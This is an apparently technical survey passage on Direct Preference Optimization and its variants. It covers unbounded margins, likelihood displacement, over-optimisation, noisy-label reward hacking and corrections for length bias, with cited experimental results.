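Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024, first posted in 2023) that β cannot prevent this. A margin of 1.39 requires a difference in log-ratios of 13.9 at β = 0.1 and of 2.8 at β = 0.5, but an infinite margin requires an infinite difference at any β. The best policy for the observed labels gives the rejected response a probability of zero, so the penalty for leaving the reference model becomes ineffective when the labels look certain. The researchers think RLHF suffers less from this because reward models underfit in practice, which keeps their rewards finite.

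*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows this growth in a small model, GPT-2 Medium, trained on 100 pairs from HH. The average gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses was 11.7 at the first epoch (pass through the data), 54.0 at the hundredth and 128.6 at the thousandth. Developers usually train for only a few epochs, so their margins stay finite, but the size of those margins then depends on when training stops.

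Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). When the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of beating another response. Log-odds have no upper limit, and going from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds slightly more to them than going from 50 to 90 per cent. IPO maximises the probability of winning instead, which cannot exceed 1. Its loss for a pair is

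$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \rho_w - \rho_l$$

Here *h* is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, which is the DPO margin divided by β, and τ has the same role as β. The factor of one half comes from counting each pair in both orders. The target for *h* is 1/τ when the winner comes first, and 0 when the loser comes first, which also flips the sign of *h*. The best compromise is halfway between the two targets, at 1/(2τ).

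With τ = 0.1, the target is 5. That is exactly the difference the weather pair had reached partway through training. IPO would be finished with that pair, and would pull the difference back if it grew further, while DPO would keep widening it. If a pair appears many times, the two losses aim for these margins, with τ equal to β:

| Observed win rate | DPO's target margin | IPO's target margin |
|---|---|---|
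| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

Mistaking an 80 per cent preference for a unanimous one does little harm under IPO. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, still presents IPO as a prominent example of how to stop margins growing without bound.

All of this can happen without a spurious cue, because the two responses in the example need not differ systematically. But unbounded growth can strengthen a cue that always marks the winner, like the reward tags in Jia and Wu's multiple-choice questions. In the log-linear theory, DPO would keep raising that cue's weight as long as training continued, whereas IPO would stop at a finite value.

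IPO does not remove the cue, though. Setting the gradient of its average loss to zero in the log-linear model gives

$$\tilde\theta_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

When τ = β, this is the linearised DPO equilibrium with every weight divided by four. In the first row of the earlier two-feature example, the cue's weight drops from 0.27 to 0.07 and the core feature's from 0.67 to 0.17. All the margins shrink by the same factor, so the policy favours the same responses as before. IPO can even preserve a cue that would fade relative to the core feature under long DPO training. In the earlier example with error-free labels, the cue would keep a sixth of the core feature's weight under IPO, however long training went on.

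### Chosen responses that become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall even while both responses become less likely. In the GPT-2 run, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, while the average for the rejected responses fell further, from −258.9 to −436.9. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Because probabilities add up to one, other responses must become more likely. The researchers call displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

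Their simplest experiment used one prompt at a time and one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used DPO to teach the model to prefer one word to another. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred and rejected words | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
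|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

Some of these falls were harmless because the probability moved to the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space. But when the two words had similar meanings, words with the opposite meaning often gained probability too.

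This happens because of how a language model scores words. It multiplies its internal state, a list of numbers, by a vector for each word. A DPO step moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. If the two words are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share.

Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and each word is represented by two numbers, the first for negation and the second for emphasis. "No" is at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0), so "No" minus "Never" is (−0.2, −1). A step of that size lowers the score of "Never" by 1.24 and the score of "No" by 0.2, and raises the score of "Yes" by 0.2. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but the model becomes more likely to give the opposite answer. Real training also changes the word vectors. Razin and colleagues allow for that in their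 theorem and find that displacement has the same two causes, which are similarity between the preferred and rejected words and the presence of other words that lie along the difference between them.

For longer responses, they measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal states over the words of the chosen and rejected responses. Then

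$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The researchers trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with low, middling and high scores. The chosen responses gained probability in the sets with the lowest scores, and lost more probability as scores increased. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

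Displacement did the most damage in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of responses to unsafe prompts and labelled refusals as better than compliance. In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The training was meant to make the models refuse more, but DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores increased refusals instead. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves results on general benchmarks, so displacement may often be benign there.

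### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) attributes part of the fall in likelihood to the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Suppose four possible next words have probabilities of 90, 5, 4 and 1 per cent, and a training step pushes down the last one. Because of the softmax, the step also raises the score of every other word in proportion to its current probability. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 95.8, 2.3, 1.8 and 0.2 per cent. The leading word gains almost six percentage points, mostly from the two words that the step did not target, since the rejected word had only one point to lose.

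Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the model already gives one word a very high probability and when the rejected word was unlikely to begin with, as is common with off-policy data (responses written by people or other models). None of the responses they tracked became more likely during DPO, including those similar to the chosen response. The probability presumably went to whatever was already most likely, which could explain why some models repeat the same phrases after DPO. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the fall in likelihood worse.

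The softmax alone need not make the chosen response less likely. If the 5 per cent word in the example belonged to the chosen response, an equal upward push would raise it to 12.6 per cent. But real responses soon diverge, and the model then predicts their next words from different preceding text, so the two pushes no longer balance as neatly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that squeezing is more complicated in practice. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, attributes the problem to rejected responses that are too easy. The loss on such pairs is already small, but the push against the rejected response can still be large and noisy.

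Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, give another explanation for why the rejected response dominates training. They show that the gradient of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$ times as large as the gradient for the chosen one. If the rejected response is 100 times less likely than the chosen one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to changes in its probability. They contrast this with reward models, whose two gradients are balanced.

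The contrast is weaker than it looks because training adjusts scores rather than probabilities. Changing an unlikely response's score barely changes its probability, which cancels the large factor. DPO's two gradients are also equal and opposite with respect to log-probabilities. The imbalance in real training must therefore come from how the network links the two responses to each other and to the rest of its output.

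In more informative experiments, Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan 2 models on maths problems, with chosen and rejected solutions from different sources. The table gives the percentage of test answers that received full marks from GPT-4.

| Chosen solution | Rejected solution | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
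| Textbook-style reference | Model's own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Model's own | Qwen1.5 7B | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Textbook-style reference | Qwen1.5 7B | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Each model did best when it had written both the chosen and rejected solutions, which was also when the rejected responses lost probability most slowly. Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage to milder displacement. But in the other three DPO runs the chosen and rejected solutions came from different authors, so a model could tell them apart by style, as in Curci and colleagues' single-generator pairs. The experiment does not separate this spurious reliance from displacement, so either could explain the results.

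### Propping up the chosen response

Most remedies either keep up the probability of the chosen response directly or weaken the push to lower that of the rejected one. DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response falls below its reference probability. With log-ratios of −2 for the chosen response and −7 for the rejected one, ordinary DPO at β = 0.1 gives a positive margin of 0.5. If the penalty is five times the fall in the chosen response's log-ratio, also scaled by β, the margin becomes −0.5, and the quickest way to lower the loss is to restore the chosen response's probability.

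A simpler remedy adds a supervised fine-tuning term with a weight η:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m) - \eta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for this supervised term in a method called RPO. The method looks for the policy that does best against an adversary that can choose any reward function but is penalised for fitting the preference data badly. The adversary gives low rewards to responses about which the data provide little information, so the policy does better by keeping probability on responses like those in the data. The supervised term has this effect. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding such a term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusals further.

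Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reduce the influence of the rejected response's log-ratio in *DPO-Shift*. They report a fundamental trade-off, in both theory and experiment: a higher probability for the chosen response comes with a smaller reward margin. Their method still beat DPO on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and in a comparison of win rates. Yan and colleagues tried something similar, using separate values of β for the two responses. Lowering the rejected response's β from 0.1 helped with writing poems at first, but the benefit became inconsistent below about 0.08. They suspect that training then starts to resemble supervised fine-tuning and loses the benefits of preference learning.

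Newer methods take similar approaches. *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, limits how much training affects the chosen response and applies most of the pressure to the rejected one. With ordinary DPO in that study, the chosen response's implicit reward rose early in training but dropped sharply after step 1,000. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence from which DPO derives its loss, while *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) targets squeezing by changing the optimiser. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes squeezing from a general fall in both probabilities and from the collapse of responses that were already unlikely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue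 for DPO and its variants.

The experiments with "No" and "Never" show that displacement can happen without a spurious cue, but a cue can also cause it. Suppose a policy gives a probability of 30 per cent to an answer with two headings, 60 per cent to one with three and 10 per cent to one with ten. DPO then trains it to prefer three headings to two, and it learns this as a bonus of 0.4 in log-probability per heading. The answer with ten headings gains most from this bonus and rises to 67 per cent, while the preferred answer with three falls from 60 to 25 per cent. A similar effect may explain why, in an experiment by Geng and colleagues, a model trained to prefer three sections with headings to two wrote 81.

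In that example, a supervised term would limit the exaggeration by keeping some probability on three headings, but it would not remove the preference for three over two. The term trains the model to imitate everything about the chosen responses, so both parts of the loss would reinforce a cue present in most of them.

Filtering by similarity can add a cue. Pairs with low unadjusted CHES scores tend to have longer chosen responses, so keeping only those pairs would teach the model to prefer longer responses. Razin and colleagues adjust the scores for length to avoid this, but pairs of very different responses may also differ more in formatting or tone.

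### Policies that get worse as training goes on

Over-optimisation means that further training raises the reward being optimised while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimised for the second model's score. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that it would over-optimise too.

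*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found over-optimisation in these algorithms. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that stops widening the margin between the two summaries in a pair once it reaches a fixed size. For each they tried seven values of β. A low β gives the policy a large KL budget, so it can move far from the reference model. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

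Win rates rose with the KL budget and then fell. With large budgets, models often performed best after only a quarter of the first epoch, or about 23,000 pairs, and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and showed signs of over-optimisation almost at once. IPO degraded less than DPO, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline.

The formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, it is

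$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the data, and the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The formula's fitting error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d* fit about as well as the formula. The evidence that the curve rises and then falls is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

A developer could easily miss the decline in win rate, because for DPO and SLiC neither the training loss nor the share of pairs the policy ranked correctly predicted the win rate well. A fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses was also an ambiguous warning sign. The reference model had already learned to imitate those responses, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely on average. Win rates rose at first as that likelihood fell, and dropped only after it had fallen further, so some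 fall in likelihood seems to be part of normal improvement.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to how weakly the data constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely at first, and the data contain one win for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. That is true of a policy that gives A and B 50 per cent each, but also of one that gives them 1 per cent each and gives 98 per cent to C, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated environment with a single preference, all three losses moved probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

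That example involves no cue, and the same study suggests that reliance on a simple cue need not get worse as a policy drifts further. Response length alone predicted implicit reward best in the smallest model and, at every model size, under small KL budgets, where over-optimisation was mildest. The researchers propose that a policy with little room to change learns the simplest features first. This agrees with the log-linear theory, in which a correlated cue can gain weight early and lose it later. Stopping early, the easiest protection against over-optimisation, can therefore leave a policy more reliant on the cue than longer training would. Continued optimisation can still amplify a cue when a biased judge supplies new labels, as happened with bold text and lists in Zhang and colleagues' repeated rounds of DPO.

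Later work goes beyond describing the hump. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how much true reward a given number of comparisons can support, whatever the method. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) seeks formal guarantees for DPO specifically.

### Reward hacking by bad luck

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study what happens when chance decides the label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response C that is worse than response A by one unit of reward still wins about 27 per cent of comparisons with A. If the data contain many comparisons for A but only one for C, and C happens to win it, DPO can put a lot of probability on C. They call this Type I reward hacking. In Type II, a good response appears rarely and happens to lose, so training suppresses something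 the model already did well.

They prove that both can happen with only three possible responses. In their Type I example, DPO and IPO have at least about a 10 per cent chance of ending up more than 0.15 below the best achievable reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. No choice of β or τ prevents this, and it can occur even if the policy stays close to the reference model. In the Type II example, the starting model is already the best available, and training has the same chance of making it worse by more than 0.1. Adding a supervised term does not help in the Type II example.

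Their method, POWER-DL, treats the two problems separately. To counter Type I, it replaces the KL penalty with a term that encourages the policy to spread its probability across responses, and it makes pessimistic estimates for responses that the data cover thinly. The practical version divides log-probabilities by response length and includes a supervised term. To counter Type II, it uses dynamic labels, which move towards the model's current predictions during training. On thinly covered comparisons, the label reaches the model's prediction before the model has changed much, and the gradient shrinks towards zero. On well-covered comparisons, the model learns the observed preference first.

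Rashidinejad and Tian tested the method on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The "base" columns are for models that had only supervised fine-tuning and were then trained on existing preference data. The "chat" columns are for Meta's finished chat model, trained further on pairs of its own responses. The scores are length-adjusted win rates (per cent) against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | HelpSteer2, base | HelpSteer2, chat | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, chat |
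|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.02 | 33.41 | 4.76 | 33.41 |
| DPO | 18.52 | 40.87 | 22.53 | 44.20 |
| IPO | 20.11 | 42.95 | 10.55 | 36.63 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 18.33 | 39.85 | 19.11 | 45.98 |
| POWER | 29.57 | 43.52 | 23.72 | 46.93 |
| POWER-DL | 31.52 | 47.16 | 27.00 | 48.97 |

POWER-DL beat DPO by up to 13.0 points here and by up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge. Dynamic labels accounted for 2 to 3.6 points of the gain over DPO. IPO did slightly better than DPO with HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs in the base setting) and much worse with UltraFeedback (about 61,000). The supervised term helped in only one of the four settings. Bounded margins and better-supported chosen responses therefore do not guarantee a better model. The scores also come from an AI judge with its own biases, so they cannot show whether any of these methods reduced reliance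 on spurious cues.

POWER-DL has no obvious mechanism for removing a common cue. It relies less on labels where there is little evidence, but a cue found in most pairs has more evidence than almost anything else in the data. Any particular pair may occur only once, while longer responses can be preferred in tens of thousands of pairs. Length normalisation might weaken the length cue, but dynamic labels would treat bold text or a generator's frequent phrases as well-established preferences.

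## Length: the most studied cue and the corrections made for it

Length is easy to measure, and researchers have designed more corrections for it than for any other cue. This makes it a good test of the approach of identifying a cue and changing the loss to counter it. If the approach fails for length, it is unlikely to work for a cue as vague as tone.

### How much of the improvement was length

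In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied length in the older method, where PPO optimises the score from a separate reward model. They used three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of answers to open-ended questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic conversations). PPO produced longer answers with higher reward scores on all three. The researchers then grouped answers into 20-token bands to measure how much scores rose among answers of similar length. This rise was 2 per cent of the total gain on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

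They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. AI judges compared the resulting answers with answers from the model before PPO. Those earlier answers averaged 100 tokens on WebGPT, 203 on Stack and 59 on RLCD. The table gives average lengths and win rates.

| Dataset | PPO with reward model | PPO with length-only reward | Longest of eight ordinary answers |
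|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 230 tokens, 58% | 118 tokens, 56% | 141 tokens, 48% |
| Stack | 257 tokens, 58% | 252 tokens, 59% | 249 tokens, 57% |
| RLCD | 94 tokens, 63% | 98 tokens, 64% | 117 tokens, 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the reward model, but length alone did not determine the judges' preferences. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight ordinary answers was longer than the answers from the model trained for length, yet it won only about half the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference, because a model that must write more without moving far from its starting point may become more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53 per cent on WebGPT and 51 per cent on RLCD.

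DPO also made answers longer, but by less than PPO did. With DPO, average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

### Why DPO makes answers longer

One cause is that preference data usually favour longer responses. The longer response won 56 per cent of the time on WebGPT, 60 per cent on Stack and 63 per cent on RLCD, and the figure can exceed 80 per cent when a single pair of models writes every response. But even a small imbalance can have a large effect. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens in HH, compared with 75.7 for rejected ones, and 37.9 in TL;DR, compared with 35.2. After DPO on these datasets, Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters wrote answers about twice as long on average, and a smaller β made them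 longer still.

Response length had little or no relation to implicit reward on the training pairs, but it explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in implicit reward on answers that the trained policies wrote themselves. Many of these answers were longer than almost anything in the training data, so the training pairs could not have taught the policies to avoid such lengths.

The other cause is that the loss sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response. Suppose an update raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 relative to the reference model. A 100-token response then has a log-ratio of 1, and a 400-token response has a log-ratio of 4. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 and 0.4. If the long response is the chosen one, the margin is 0.3 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.554, even though the update raised the log-probability of every token in both responses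 equally.

If the short response is the chosen one, the same update raises the loss to 0.854, so training pushes the other way. The sum therefore makes the loss more sensitive to length, but whether answers get longer or shorter depends on the data. If chosen and rejected responses had the same average length, these pushes would cancel at the start of training.

The derivation of DPO requires summing the log-probabilities of the tokens, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. A loss that uses an average instead no longer exactly solves the reinforcement-learning problem that DPO started from.

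Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, explain the second cause differently. They argue that the loss is more sensitive to whichever response is less probable, and long responses are nearly always less probable. This explanation relies on the same ratio of gradients as Yan and colleagues' account of falling likelihoods, and both have the same weakness. The number of tokens in the sum is a safer explanation.

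### A penalty for extra tokens

Park and colleagues' correction, R-DPO, starts from the reinforcement-learning objective and subtracts α|*y*| from the reward, where |*y*| is the number of tokens in the response. The same algebra as for DPO then gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

When the chosen response is longer, the added term accounts for part of the win and leaves less for the policy to learn, so the plus sign doesn't reward length as it may seem to. With α = 0.01, the gradient weight at the start of training is 0.269 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer and 0.731 if it is 100 tokens shorter, compared with 0.5 without the term. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter response won.

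The log-linear theory shows how large α should be. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and give each extra token a weight of $v_{\text{len}}$, the loss is lowest when training changes the policy's weight on length by

$$\tilde\theta_{\text{len}} = \frac{v_{\text{len}} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose 100 extra tokens raise a response's chance of winning from 50 to 57 per cent, which is a weight of 0.003 per token. R-DPO with α = 0.003 then leaves the reference model's preference for length unchanged. With α = 0.001 it removes a third of the preference for length that training would otherwise add, and with α = 0.005 it trains the policy to prefer shorter answers.

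In Park and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made answers much shorter at the same β without significantly changing GPT-4's verdicts. Penalised models at low β also had win rates close to 20 per cent better on HH and 15 per cent better on TL;DR than ordinary DPO models at β = 0.5 that wrote answers of similar length. However, a lower β also lets a policy move further from the reference model, which may explain part of the improvement.

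One pair of runs on HH avoids this problem by using β = 0.1 for both. With ordinary DPO, answers nearly doubled in length during the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate peaked then, while length and KL divergence kept growing. The penalised model's answers hardly got longer, and its win rate rose steadily over two epochs. It finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with answers about half as long and less than 40 per cent of the KL divergence. DPO's early peak may therefore come at least partly from learning length first.

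In practice, α is hard to choose. Park and colleagues used values up to 0.1 on HH and up to 0.5 on TL;DR, while *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) used 0.003 after a search. A value that works for short summaries can overwhelm the preference signal in long answers.

### Changing how tokens count

Other corrections change the sum itself. If $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, length-normalised DPO divides each one by the number of tokens in that response:

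$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\rho_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{\rho_l}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

In the earlier example, a gain of 0.01 per token now counts as 0.01 for both responses, so it no longer changes the margin. The developers of Tülu 3 recommended this loss, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) followed their recommendation when comparing preference datasets, mostly with β = 5. That paper describes DPO as inherently length-normalised, which is true of the variant it used but not of the standard loss.

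Length normalisation does not stop a policy from learning to write longer responses. Every response ends with a stop token, which is 1/100 of a 100-token response but 1/400 of a 400-token one. If the policy lowers the stop token's probability by the same factor in both, the average log-ratio of the short response falls four times as much. This reduces the loss when the long response is chosen. The Olmo 3 team used a length-normalised loss and still found that its models learned to give longer answers.

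Evidence on whether length normalisation improves quality is mixed. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes it as giving more concise answers and more stable training. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) tested it with a method that gives some tokens more influence than others, and found that it significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Normalisation also reduced the effective β, so the test changed two things at once.

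SimPO, which Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen introduced in 2024, goes further and drops the reference model. *SteadyThought* (2026) gives its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)$$

Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the policy's average log-probabilities per token for the chosen and rejected responses, and γ is a target margin. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the gradient weight stays above one half until the chosen response's average log-probability is 0.5 higher than the rejected one's. SimPO needs less memory than DPO, but its loss has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

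SamPO, by Junru Lu and colleagues (2024), keeps DPO's reference model and its sum of per-token log-ratios, but randomly samples tokens from the longer response so that both responses contribute the same number. In the earlier example, it would use 100 of the 400 tokens, giving both responses a log-ratio of 1. On average, its margin is the difference between the two per-token averages, multiplied by the length of the shorter response. SamPO is therefore close to length-normalised DPO, but gives more weight to pairs where both responses are long.

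Liu and colleagues' own method, LD-DPO, treats the extra part of the longer response separately. If $l_p$ is the length of the shorter response, LD-DPO replaces the log-probability of each response by

$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{l_p}\log p(y_i) \;+\; \alpha\sum_{i=l_p+1}^{|y|}\log p(y_i)$$

where $p(y_i)$ is the probability of token *i* given the prompt and the tokens before it. With α = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and with α = 0 it ignores everything beyond the length of the shorter response. If the reference model's probabilities have the same weighting, α = 0.5 gives the 400-token response a log-ratio of 2.5 instead of 4. This α is a different setting from the one in R-DPO.

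### How the corrections compare

Because AI judges tend to favour longer answers, AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate, which Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as one predictor, and calculate what the win rate would be if that difference were zero. The adjustment discounts extra length whether it comes from padding or useful detail.

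Liu and colleagues compared most of the corrections in this way after training models on UltraFeedback. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo and average response length in tokens.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, chat | Qwen2 7B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4%, 167 | 38.3%, 326 | 34.1%, 373 |
| DPO | 12.6%, 235 | 40.2%, 393 | 35.6%, 437 |
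| R-DPO | 12.2%, 155 | 41.1%, 318 | 38.9%, 365 |
| SimPO | 10.0%, 194 | 39.1%, 374 | 35.1%, 430 |
| SamPO | 14.6%, 200 | 40.8%, 368 | 37.1%, 399 |
| LD-DPO | 16.8%, 144 | 44.0%, 308 | 40.9%, 356 |

Every correction gave shorter answers than DPO, and LD-DPO had the shortest answers and the best win rates. But the comparison comes from the paper that introduced LD-DPO, which tests ten values of α for LD-DPO and reports one setting each for R-DPO and SimPO. The R-DPO penalty was 0.05 per token, so a pair whose chosen response was 100 tokens longer than the rejected one began with a gradient weight of only 0.007, which gave R-DPO almost no chance to learn from it.

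A 2025 comparison ranks the methods differently. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) introduces POET, which cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter one before training. This is the α = 0 version of LD-DPO. With a Mistral 7B base model on AlpacaEval 2, the results were:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average characters |
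|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.9% | 10.6% | 1,569 |
| DPO with SamPO | 22.4% | 15.6% | 1,319 |
| DPO with POET | 24.7% | 17.7% | 1,401 |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 18.0% | 1,777 |
| SimPO with SamPO | 19.6% | 17.6% | 1,789 |
| SimPO with POET | 24.2% | 23.7% | 1,939 |

Here SimPO clearly beat DPO and produced longer answers, but in Liu and colleagues' three settings above it did slightly worse than DPO and produced shorter ones. Adding SamPO to SimPO changed almost nothing, as expected if SimPO's averaging already makes the same correction.

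Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested the corrections on MultiPref, which records individual judgements from 227 human annotators. When one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, the longer one won 73 per cent of the time. Their own method adds a learned bias term to the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m + b\,\Delta), \qquad \Delta \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

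Δ is 1 if the chosen response is at least 1.5 times as long as the rejected one, −1 if the reverse holds, and 0 otherwise. The simplest version learns one *b* for all annotators. R-DPO has the same structure but sets the size of the correction before training.

| Method | Tokens, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gap | Tokens, Llama 3.1 8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
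| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

The gap measures how much better the policy's implicit reward predicts annotators' choices when the two answers in a pair differ greatly in length than it does on other pairs. SamPO did not shorten answers here, and the smaller model wrote longer answers than it did with DPO. This is strong evidence that equalising the number of tokens does not remove a preference that comes from the data.

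R-DPO's negative gap is doubtful evidence that it has reversed the length bias, although Ferrara and colleagues read it that way. A policy with no length bias should also have a negative gap, because it should predict biased annotators worse on the pairs where their bias matters. The researchers' own experiment with planted cues supports this objection. They added signatures to responses and simulated annotators who favoured certain groups of names. When they later adjusted a DPO policy until it chose those names about half the time, its gap was −0.05, close to R-DPO's gap on length.

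These comparisons don't support a single ranking. The results depend on the starting model, the preference data and how carefully the researchers tuned each method.

### When length is a sign of quality

Preference labels alone cannot determine how much of the preference for length to remove. Ferrara and colleagues prove that their model predicts exactly the same votes if the policy's reward for the cue rises by some amount and every annotator's estimated bias falls by the same amount. The data therefore fit equally well whether long answers are better or annotators merely like them. Someone has to choose between these explanations, and Ferrara and colleagues call that choice normative.

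By default, training starts from the reference model with the bias *b* set to zero. In practice, *b* then captured most of the shared preference, and the policy's use of the cue stayed closer to the reference model's. A developer can set a target for names, such as using each group equally often, but length has no obvious target because the right length depends on the question.

Experiments suggest that removing all influence of length loses useful information. Liu and colleagues found that LD-DPO worked best with α at 0.3 for Llama 2 13B Chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B Instruct. For Llama 3, lowering α below 0.5 made answers little shorter but reduced quality scores. The end of a long response evidently contains some of what makes it better. POET still got good results with α = 0, so this loss can be worth accepting.

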